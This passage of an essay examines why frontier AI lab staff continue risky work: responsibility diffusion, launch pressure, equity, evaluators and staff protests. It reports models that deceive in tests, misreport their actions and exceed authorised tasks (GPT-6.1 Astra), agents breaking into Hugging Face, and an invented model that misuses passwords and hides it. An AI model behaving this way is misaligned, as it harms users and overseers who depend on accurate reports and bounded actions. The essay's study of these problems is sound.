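| Advantageous comparison | Sets it beside something worse | "At least we run safety tests. Look at the others." |
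| Displacement of responsibility | Attributes it to someone in authority | "Leadership set the launch date. I just train the model." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads it over the group | "Four hundred people worked on this run." |
| Distorting the consequences | Ignores, minimises or doubts the harm | "Nobody has shown me an actual victim." |
| Dehumanisation | Stops seeing those affected as people | "That's only 0.01% of sessions." |
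| Attribution of blame | Blames the victims or the circumstances | "If a hospital runs software that old, what does it expect?" |

Several of these sentences could be true. Leadership may well have set the date, and a rival may be more careless. A true sentence becomes a means of disengagement when the person saying it stops thinking too early. An engineer who says that leadership set the date, and then asks whether leadership has seen her test results, has not disengaged.

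Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, notes that techniques like those on Bandura's list let people switch their moral concerns on and off. He thinks the first step is to teach AI staff about their own psychological biases and the pressures of their situation, rather than about the biases of machines. Bandura's list is a guide to what one might find, not evidence that people at any laboratory think this way. It is also easier to apply to colleagues than to oneself.

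David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus found something close to displacement when they interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects for their 2023 study, *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. Modern software consists of modules, pieces that one developer can use without knowing how another built them. Modules save a great deal of effort, but the person who makes one may never learn what it ends up doing.

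The engineers Widder and Nafus spoke to often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer. They thought they lacked the power or ability to deal with them, or that the job belonged to someone earlier or later in the chain. Some of the work also fell to low-status staff. Widder and Nafus criticise checklists that assume one person can see and control a whole system, and do not describe the engineers as callous. They suggest starting from the relationships a developer already has with the people before and after her in the chain.

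Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common the attitude is. A frontier laboratory also differs from a chain of separate firms, because a pretraining researcher works for the same company as the people who test and release her model, and can often talk to them in person. She has less reason than a volunteer on an open-source project to say that she can't see what happens next.

### When AI does the research

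AI systems also do some of the work. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

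These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the second one. They also don't show how responsibility is divided between Claude and the staff. A person who writes 20% of the code could make every important decision or approve everything after a glance.

Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, because such systems cannot choose not to act as they do. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues that gaps in responsibility often arise because so many people design, train, deploy and govern a system, not because the system has moral agency. If that is right, responsibility for a research project led by Claude must fall on people, including those who assigned the project, supervised it or trained Claude. At Anthropic these people are all colleagues, so the company can't blame an outside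 supplier.

People do not always judge this way. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether someone can escape blame by handing a task to a machine. The 149 participants solved ten picture puzzles in a laboratory at a German university in 2019. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide another participant's bonus. The delegate was another person for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

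Participants could then raise or cut the pay of the person who had made this choice for them, by up to €4. They set separate amounts for success and failure, both for a person who had delegated and for one who had not. After a success, delegating made no significant difference. When a machine delegate failed, participants gave the person who had delegated an average of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for someone who had failed using their own answers. When the delegate was human, the amounts were €0.83 and €0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

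Feier and colleagues conclude that people can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to machines, but they measured what others paid, and nobody reported feeling less guilty. The evidence that others are more lenient when people delegate to machines is also thin. Delegating had a just significant effect on payments for machines and no significant effect for humans, which does not establish that the two effects differ. The difference is about 35 cents, and the paper reports no direct test of it. Participants did not seem to expect the leniency. They delegated to the machine 56% of the time and to a person 46% of the time, a difference that could also be chance.

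Newer experiments suggest the opposite. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 people recruited online read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit then found that the team had made a serious mistake or, in one version, a minor one, but did not say who was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the employee. Some judged the employee from outside, and others imagined being the employee.

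| Study | Whom participants judged | The team's mistake | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | Someone else | Falsified client information | about 65 | 51.4 |
| 2 | Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Themselves | Loans that clients couldn't repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Someone else | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 |
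| 4 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the human more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI system as less free to choose. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. The pattern is more consistent than the result from Germany, but all four studies used imaginary banks, and the team had not registered its plans in advance. The scale also left out the bank's managers and the system's developers, whom many people would have held partly responsible.

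The two sets of results are compatible because they compare different things. The German participants judged someone who had handed over the whole task, while the bank employee was still working on the loans and presumably could have overruled the AI. An engineer who reviews Claude's code is more like the bank employee. If Claude leads a project for weeks and she checks on it only occasionally, she is more like the person who delegated, and observers may judge her more leniently as she supervises less. But she would deserve less leniency if she had chosen to supervise so little.

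People may also blame the reviewer too much. Feier and colleagues mention the "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for a human operator who is blamed for a failure outside their control. A reviewer who must approve more code in a day than anyone could read in a week is in that position.

### Named sign-off

One remedy is to name a person who must approve each important step. Thompson proposes a broader remedy, in which organisations appoint overseers to monitor how the organisation works and make or recommend changes before a disaster happens. If the overseers neglect this, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people caused the disaster. In the earlier example, an overseer would be responsible for making sure that the two teams shared what they knew about the tests.

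Thompson criticises the official commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks for refusing to judge individuals. One of its chairs explained that naming culprits would have split the commission and dominated the news. Thompson understands these political reasons but thinks that an inquiry that doesn't assign individual responsibility gives future officials poor guidance.

The main objection is that a good overseer must be both independent and well informed, and Thompson admits that these requirements conflict. People learn how an organisation really works by spending years inside it and befriending its staff, which makes them less independent. Dario Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees is meant to provide both. A signature can also become a formality, or give everyone else a reason to stop checking. Naming a responsible person helps only if she has the time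 to check the work and the power to refuse to sign.

### Shared responsibility

Another approach is for people to accept responsibility that nobody else clearly bears. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* develops a version of this approach for medicine, where a radiologist may defer to an AI system whose reasoning is opaque. It builds on the philosopher John Danaher's idea that people can face a hard choice openly and live with the consequences instead of passing the decision to someone else. A whole laboratory team might agree in advance to answer for what its model does, including behaviour that none of them intended.

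This encourages people to look beyond their own module, as the designer of the firefighters' clothing should have done. But Thompson warns that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything. Bandura's mechanism of diffusion works this way, and "we all own safety" can also help people disengage. A team can partly avoid this by giving each member a specific duty, such as reading the test report or phoning the security team. The shared promise then covers whatever those duties miss.

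### Oaths for scientists

Joseph Rotblat, who had left the atomic bomb project, suggested a voluntary Hippocratic oath for scientists when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. *Climate Change and Professional Responsibility* proposes a code of ethics for engineers, modelled on the Declaration of Helsinki, which sets standards for medical research on people. Supporters of such a code say that it can set higher standards than the law, and that professions are a neglected alternative to individual or government action.

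The evidence on codes of ethics is discouraging. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave software developers and students a set of ethical dilemmas. Telling them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, had no observed effect on their decisions. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) cites that result and reports a similar gap from interviews at five companies. Every respondent said that considering ethics was useful but that their development practices did not take it into account. The interview study is old and included only six people, none of whom worked at a frontier laboratory.

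An oath might be more effective than a code that people merely read. Hagendorff notes that people who make a public commitment feel strongly obliged to keep it. But the oath has to be specific enough for them to know what they have promised. A researcher who thinks Anthropic makes the world safer and one who has resigned from it could both swear to do no harm, and each could believe that only the other had broken the oath. A promise such as "I will not help to train a larger model until I have read the safety report on the last one" would be much easier to check, and a laboratory's staff could make it without waiting for the rest of the profession.

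## What in a laboratory's organisation keeps the work moving?

In a quiet month, a team can easily promise to read the last safety report before it trains a larger model. It may have to keep that promise two weeks before a launch, when everyone is tired and a rival has just released something better. Whether it does depends partly on how the company sets dates, pays and hires people, shares information and decides promotions. These arrangements can keep the work moving quickly even when hardly anyone there wants to hurry.

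### Rivals' release dates

A laboratory whose competitor is about to release a better model risks losing customers each week it waits, so it sets a release date that engineers, salespeople and customers plan around. Safety testing has to fit into the time that remains, and it is easy to shorten because nobody can say in advance how many tests are enough.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, looked for effects of this kind at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft by comparing company policies and public statements with press reports and academic work. For each company he asked what ethics structures existed, whether they could influence decisions, how strong the competition was, whether staff could get something delayed, and what happened in the end.

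Frimpong mainly distinguishes visibility from influence. All four companies had published principles and some form of ethics or safety review, but the reviewers often had only an advisory role and could seldom change a strategic decision under pressure. He calls this ethics suppression. It differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for its reputation. A company could be sincere about its review board and still schedule launches so tightly that the board has no time to object. He found that Google spread responsibility for ethics across engineering, policy, legal, product and research teams, which made the subject prominent but left it unclear who could settle a dispute.

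Frimpong worked alone from public documents and interviewed nobody, so he could not see cases in which ethics staff quietly got their way. He also chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public controversies, so he had no unhurried company to compare them with. Some of his evidence fits his explanation poorly. The ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whom he describes as dismissed, left Google in the winter of 2020–21, well over a year before ChatGPT set off the race to release chatbots. He found fewer signs of conflict at Microsoft but still treats it as another example of the same risk. His distinction is useful, but he has not shown that competition is the reason ethics staff lack influence.

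Competitors' launch dates do not always determine a laboratory's release schedule, either. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a planned October release on the same day that Anthropic launched a competing model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

### Shares and stock listings

Pay in company shares can keep work moving in two ways. People who must wait to own their shares, as Jacob Coxon had to, have a reason to put off leaving. Those who already own shares gain from whatever raises the company's value. A coming stock listing adds to the pressure because it lets people sell their shares and draws investors' attention to the next product. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a listing in June, and that OpenAI was preparing its own at a reported target of more than $1 trillion. She thought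 both companies were struggling to balance safety with models that would win over developers before they listed.

Owning shares gives employees a financial reason to avoid accidents as well as delays, because both can lower the price. For an engineer with $2 million in shares, a month's delay to a launch that lowered the price by 3% would cost $60,000. If launching on time carried a 2% chance of an incident that would cut the price by 40%, her expected loss would be 0.8%, or $16,000. She would gain financially from launching on time unless the chance of an incident exceeded 7.5%. Her shares therefore give her a reason to care about likely accidents that investors would notice, but much less reason to care about unlikely catastrophes. They give her a reason to care about harm to other people only to the extent that it would affect the price.

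These numbers are invented. Staff sometimes act against their financial interests, as Coxon did when he gave up his Anthropic shares. Anthropic itself announced the delay to its next pretraining run six days after its shares reportedly fell below their listing price. But people who keep quiet to protect their shares leave no public record, so nobody knows how common they are.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that outside reviewers should not hold equity in the company they assess, though Anthropic's own risk assessors presumably hold some in Anthropic.

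### Belief in the mission

If a laboratory hires people who think it makes the world safer, they will see falling behind competitors as a loss for everyone. Anyone who proposes a delay then has to answer a moral objection as well as a commercial one. Shaya Zarkesh described this effect at Anthropic. Nolan notes that Anthropic had largely avoided the public resignations seen at OpenAI, which could mean that belief in the mission kept people loyal or, equally, that the company gave them less to object to.

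People who share a purpose can still find that their concerns don't change the work. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems against human trafficking, in settings that included law enforcement, commercial firms, research and support for survivors. Many were strongly committed to the cause, but their professions and institutions affected which problems they recognised as ethical, and some concerns were narrowed, were postponed or never affected the system. These organisations are very different from a frontier laboratory, but the study is still a good reason to doubt that a company can rely on hiring conscientious people to ensure that ethical concerns are addressed.

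Much of the resistance also comes from believers. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who publicly backed Coxon, work on safety at Anthropic. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, which someone who cared only about the salary would have had little reason to do.

### Secrecy and the division of work

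When the facts that would reveal a danger are split between teams, as in the earlier example of the misleading test results, the work can continue without anyone deciding that it should. Secrecy makes this worse by limiting whom a researcher can ask.

The laboratories value secrecy. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture even from outside evaluators who work in its offices, because they may also work for other companies. This does not show that the companies keep their own staff uninformed. The laboratory researchers Field and colleagues interviewed talked regularly at work about AI improving itself.

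Dividing the work can also slow it down. If a launch needs approval from five teams, any one of them can stop it, provided it has the power to refuse. If all five can only comment, as Frimpong suggests was often the case at Google, the division mostly makes it easier for people to assume that someone else will act.

### Long hours and friends at work

Someone who works every evening has little time to read a safety report or consider whether a project is wise. If most of her friends work there too, she may also hear few outside opinions, and objecting to a project could strain those friendships.

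The evidence from frontier laboratories consists of anecdotes, such as those about Boris Cherny programming on nights and weekends and Coxon's parties in London. Cherny loved his project, so his long hours were probably as much a result of his absorption in it as a cause.

Friends can also spread doubt, like the one who tried to talk Coxon out of pretraining. A close social circle strengthens what its members already think, which in AI safety often includes a good deal of fear. An exhausted testing team, meanwhile, will probably run fewer repeat tests.

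### Rewards for launching

A launch is a visible achievement for which particular people can take credit. A manager who prevents an accident by waiting has nothing comparable to show, because nobody can be sure that the accident would have happened. If promotions depend on visible achievements, they will tend to reward launches even when executives sincerely value caution. Laboratories reveal little about how they decide promotions and bonuses, so the best evidence comes from ordinary firms.

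Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied one technology organisation in 2023 for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI). They spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions, and interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists. The data scientists mostly ignored the templates, workflows and training that the governance team had prepared, and put client deadlines first. One team filled in its risk assessment afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. Another practitioner would use the form only if she had to.

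The researchers then tested whether better examples would help. They used an AI system to write short stories about surprising harms from the kinds of product that practitioners were building. In one, a maintenance system gives low priority to a lift that hardly anyone uses, and a disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who read more ordinary ones, and they thought of more kinds of harm. The trial shows that indifference can change, but not that practitioners would delay a product that a client is expecting.

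### Ethical fatigue and ambivalence

People who do care may eventually stop pressing their concerns. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people (ten, according to its participant table) who built, managed or advised on AI systems about bias in those systems. Several participants spoke of "ethical fatigue", which Malone-Gawu links to the division of responsibility among many people and organisations. One developer described developers as "only one piece of the puzzle". Another participant said that even when people noticed bias, they could not always act on it because they still had to deliver the product.

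One participant had a much better experience in a team that built ethics checks into its normal work schedule. This is a single case, but it suggests that fatigue depends on whether raising a concern ever changes anything. People have more reason to raise concerns again if doing so has led to changes before.

Other people may be unsure what they ought to press for. For *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) interviewed 55 AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. She found that they experienced moral ambivalence, seeing reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action, and that they tried to address it. Such ambivalence may add to the momentum, because an organisation with a launch date will go ahead by default when people cannot decide whether to delay.

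Other research also finds that developers lack support more than they lack conscience. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), a paper in *AI and Society*, argues that developers do see their responsibility as wider than their role but lack a strong community to scrutinise their choices. For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and checked the results with four experts. They concluded that ethical guidance seldom reaches everyday engineering decisions.

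Of these studies, only Frimpong's set out to examine companies that train frontier models, and he did so from outside. Nahar and colleagues studied a single organisation with clients. Malone-Gawu's participants included staff of global technology firms, start-ups, government programmes and nonprofits. Murali Rani and colleagues recruited largely through their own industry contacts and online forums. Vaast interviewed AI developers more generally.

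The effect of deadlines probably applies to frontier laboratories too, since they also have deadlines and have far more money at stake. The belief that ethics is irrelevant is harder to hold there. A data scientist who predicts when lifts will need repair can easily think her model is harmless, but someone who trains a model that can break into computers can't. Frontier laboratories also employ many people whose main job is safety, and scarce specialists can object with less fear for their careers than most employees. We can't tell from these studies whether ethical fatigue is common there.

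### A release that OpenAI shelved

A safety threshold is a standard that a model must meet before the company goes ahead. It can counter the pressure to launch because people set it before they know which product it will delay. It works only if someone has the authority to enforce it.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming product Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It had improved in other ways. For example, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less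 inclined to give up when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a "trade-off" and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

This is the clearest case of ordinary internal testing changing a decision. NDTV Profit reports that researchers flagged the behaviour before OpenAI abandoned the launch. They did not need to resign or speak to the press. OpenAI had commercial reasons to go ahead, because its annual developer conference was about to begin and Anthropic was launching Claude Sonnet 5.5 that day.

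But OpenAI was under unusual outside pressure. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due later that week. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to bar it from deploying new models without external safety checks. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been embarrassing at best. The company also already had a strong model on sale. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the same test results would have stopped the launch a year earlier.

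The decision also affected the release much more than the research. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and use it in later versions of GPT-6 after more reinforcement learning. Jain said the company holds models to a particularly high standard when releasing them to users, which implies that a model can fail that standard and still be useful inside the company.

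### Outside evaluators and transferred staff

Testing a finished model just before release comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise earlier, when a company first uses a model internally. For example, a model that works against its developers could interfere with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which an outsider with access only to the model cannot inspect. Apollo tests models for a living and has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test.

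Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem by working inside the company. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this kind of inside access to METR, the nonprofit that also measures AI progress. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

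Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, still needs approval to publish. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

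Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, although Clubic notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that laboratories choose their own evaluators and can ignore them, whereas banks do not choose their regulators, who can order them to change their behaviour.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. A team of six from one of them, Apollo, will work inside the company for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so in internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it can't ask for a finding to be redacted merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms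 it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised.

It is too early to credit embedded evaluators with changing a decision. About six weeks after METR's team gained access, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, but Dario Amodei presented the delay as a precaution and did not attribute it to an evaluator's finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in companies' decisions. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still happens within the companies.

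Moving staff to safety and security can help more directly, because it gives testers time and removes people from the work that creates the pressure. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees in this way when it delayed pretraining, and together the two steps changed the company's plans. It is unclear whether the transfer will make a later decision more cautious, because better safeguards could also let the company resume pretraining sooner.

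### Two weeks before a launch

In this invented example, a laboratory plans to release a model on the 15th of the month. On the 1st, Lena, who leads a team of four testers, finds that the model used a password without permission in 6 of 200 test runs, and left this out of its final report in 4 of them. The current public model did so in 1 of 200.

Lena first has to decide whether the difference is real. If the two models were equally likely to misuse passwords, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. Nobody will thank her for delaying a launch over a fluke. Her team's three weeks of working late and the rewards for launching both encourage her to drop the matter.

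A written threshold lets a researcher compare a new model with a fixed limit instead of with the old model. Suppose the laboratory has ruled that a model may misuse passwords in at most 1% of runs. If the true rate were exactly 1%, six or more cases in 200 runs would turn up only about one time in sixty. The same results are therefore fairly strong evidence that the new model breaks the rule, though only weak evidence that it is worse than the old one, and Lena has good grounds to report them.

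She reports it on the 2nd, but she cannot tell how much harm to expect. The product team knows that the model will have access to passwords in about one session in 1,000, and the infrastructure team expects a million sessions a day. If the model misuses passwords in 3% of the sessions where it has access to them, there will be about 30 cases a day. None of the three teams can calculate this alone. An embedded evaluator can ask all of them, and so can Lena if secrecy rules allow.

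At the release meeting on the 4th, the product manager says that a rival will launch on the 17th. Someone else points out that the rival does not test for password misuse, so customers who switch will be less safe. This may be true, and it makes the delay sound irresponsible to people who believe in the company's mission. Everyone except the evaluator owns shares, but nobody mentions the share price.

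They compromise by adding an instruction that tells the model not to use passwords without permission. On the 8th, a new test finds 2 cases in 200 runs, which is exactly 1%. The product manager wants to launch. But if the instruction had done nothing and the true rate were still 3%, the model would pass such a test about 6% of the time. A team that tried five useless fixes would have roughly a one in four chance of seeing at least one pass. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved better because of it.

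Three engineers who have just moved to safety help Lena's team run 2,000 more tests by the 11th. They find 38 cases, or 1.9%. The instruction has probably helped, but not enough.

If Lena's manager can only give advice, the chief executive will weigh that 1.9% against the rival's date and may well launch with a warning to customers. If the threshold is binding, the company has to postpone the launch. The evaluator cannot stop the launch in either case, but can later report it if the company ignores its own limit. That threat is stronger if the report is due within days rather than in four months.

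The laboratory postpones the launch. On the 12th, its engineers start using the model to write code for its successor, because the threshold applies only to public releases. The model now has access to the company's passwords.

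## What can a researcher who objects do, and what has followed?

Lena's threshold does not apply to the engineers who now use the postponed model to build its successor. If she thinks this is dangerous, she can complain to her manager, sign a letter with colleagues, go to a regulator or resign. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman divided such choices into voice, which means trying to change an organisation by speaking up, and exit, which means leaving it. Loyalty makes people put off exit and try voice first.

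Hirschman thought exit and voice affect each other. Managers listen more carefully to people who could leave, so the possibility of exit strengthens voice. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and few are left to complain. One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad partly because the customers who would have complained loudest had already switched to lorries.

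The table applies his distinction to a researcher at a large laboratory. How much she could lose varies a good deal with her seniority, her savings and whether her visa depends on her job.

| Option | Voice or exit | Likely cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change projects | Partial exit | Small, perhaps some lost seniority | Ends her own part in the work, which usually continues |
| Refuse a task | Both | Strained relations, possibly dismissal | A delay if few others can do it |
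| Object internally | Voice | Time and goodwill | Can change a decision if the listener has authority |
| Sign a joint letter | Voice | Low if many sign or the company agrees | Shows colleagues and rivals how many people share the concern |
| Report to an authority | Voice | Possible retaliation and a long legal dispute | Can start an investigation if the law covers the danger |
| Resign quietly | Exit | Pay, unvested shares and influence | A delay until the company replaces her |
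| Resign publicly | Both | The same, plus publicity and perhaps fewer job offers | Usually small, occasionally very large |

### Objecting from inside

Changing projects is the easiest of these, and Jacob Coxon tried it a week before he left Anthropic. It can do some good if the researcher moves to understaffed safety work. But managers learn little from it, because they may think she just wanted a change.

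A researcher can object more clearly by refusing a task. Suppose Mara's manager asks her to add records of successful network break-ins to the training data. If she refuses alone, a colleague may do it the following week, but if all five people who understand the data refuse, the manager has to take the matter to someone more senior. In California, as in most of the United States, an employer can usually dismiss someone for refusing a lawful instruction, so whether Mara keeps her job depends largely on how hard she would be to replace.

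An internal objection can work before any harm is done, as when OpenAI's testers flagged the behaviour of GPT-6.1 Astra. It can also go badly for the person who objects. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that the firing was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this difficulty is a warning to everyone still at the company, because almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

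### Google and Project Maven

Objections are harder to ignore when thousands of people make them together. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. The number of signatures later passed 4,000, about 5% of the staff, and around a dozen employees resigned.

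In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons. The protesters had named one contract that managers could drop at modest cost, and Google needed to keep scarce specialists who could easily find work elsewhere.

Project Maven continued with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. Engineers who objected therefore kept their own work out of weapons for several years but had very little success in keeping AI out of drone warfare.

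In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter urging limits on military AI. The Pentagon, by then called the Department of War, was pressing AI companies to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected. The employees wrote that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department soon afterwards.

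### The OpenAI staff revolt

The most powerful staff protest at a frontier laboratory aimed to reverse a firing, not to slow AI development. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had taken part in the dismissal as a board member. Altman returned within a week, and most of the old board left.

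Staff can therefore overrule the people formally in charge of a frontier laboratory. OpenAI's staff could credibly threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the board could meet their demands in a day. Many acted out of loyalty to Altman or distrust of a board that had explained little, and many had a financial motive, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

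The board's duty was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors, so the revolt weakened a body meant to restrain the company. A revolt in favour of slowing down would be much harder to organise, because it would put at risk the share value that staff were protecting in 2023. Staff would also struggle to threaten to leave, since the rivals most eager to hire them are also racing to develop AI.

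### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Several people who worried about safety left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control superintelligence, resigned in May. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Most people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to be less frank. The company asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April, refused to sign even though nearly $2 million was at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released most former staff from their promise not to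 criticise it.

Kokotajlo risked losing shares he already owned, whereas Coxon gave up shares he would have owned two months later. OpenAI's policy change removed the first risk for its staff, but any company that pays in shares can still make employees wait for them. Leaving early helped Coxon's credibility, however. Exame's *Aos 27 anos, ele trabalhou no ChatGPT e no Claude* (2026) observes that people read his warning differently once they knew what he had given up.

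On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Most came from OpenAI, and six stayed anonymous. According to The Hill, they argued that without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable to the public, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. They asked the companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to support "a culture of open criticism". They also wanted anonymous ways to reach boards and regulators, and protection for people who went public after other channels had failed.

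That last request is the hardest to grant. A laboratory has good reasons to protect its security measures and training methods, and a frightened employee may misjudge what is safe to reveal. But the facts that would convince outsiders of a danger are often confidential. Coxon avoided the problem by leaving such facts out, which made Coxon's claims harder to check.

Kokotajlo has since become well known for his forecasts about AI. His case suggests that a person can keep their influence after leaving, though few people who resign attract as much attention.

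### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years later, on 28 July 2026, a much larger group of staff from rival laboratories published a short statement with their employers' approval. thezvi reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would grow beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

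They did not ask any company to slow down at that point, as Nolan (2026) stresses in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The list had 1,134 names that evening, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy in *Pacing the Frontier*. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 a few days later.

The signers included Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan, Evan Hubinger, Joe Carlsmith, and Coxon himself, who was still working on pretraining at Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who had been happily absorbed in his programming tool, also signed, so researchers can evidently enjoy the work and still want a way to slow it.

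Signers' comments on the website include rare testimony from people who make models more capable. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models were taking over more of the work every month and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down deliberately. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a dangerous race.

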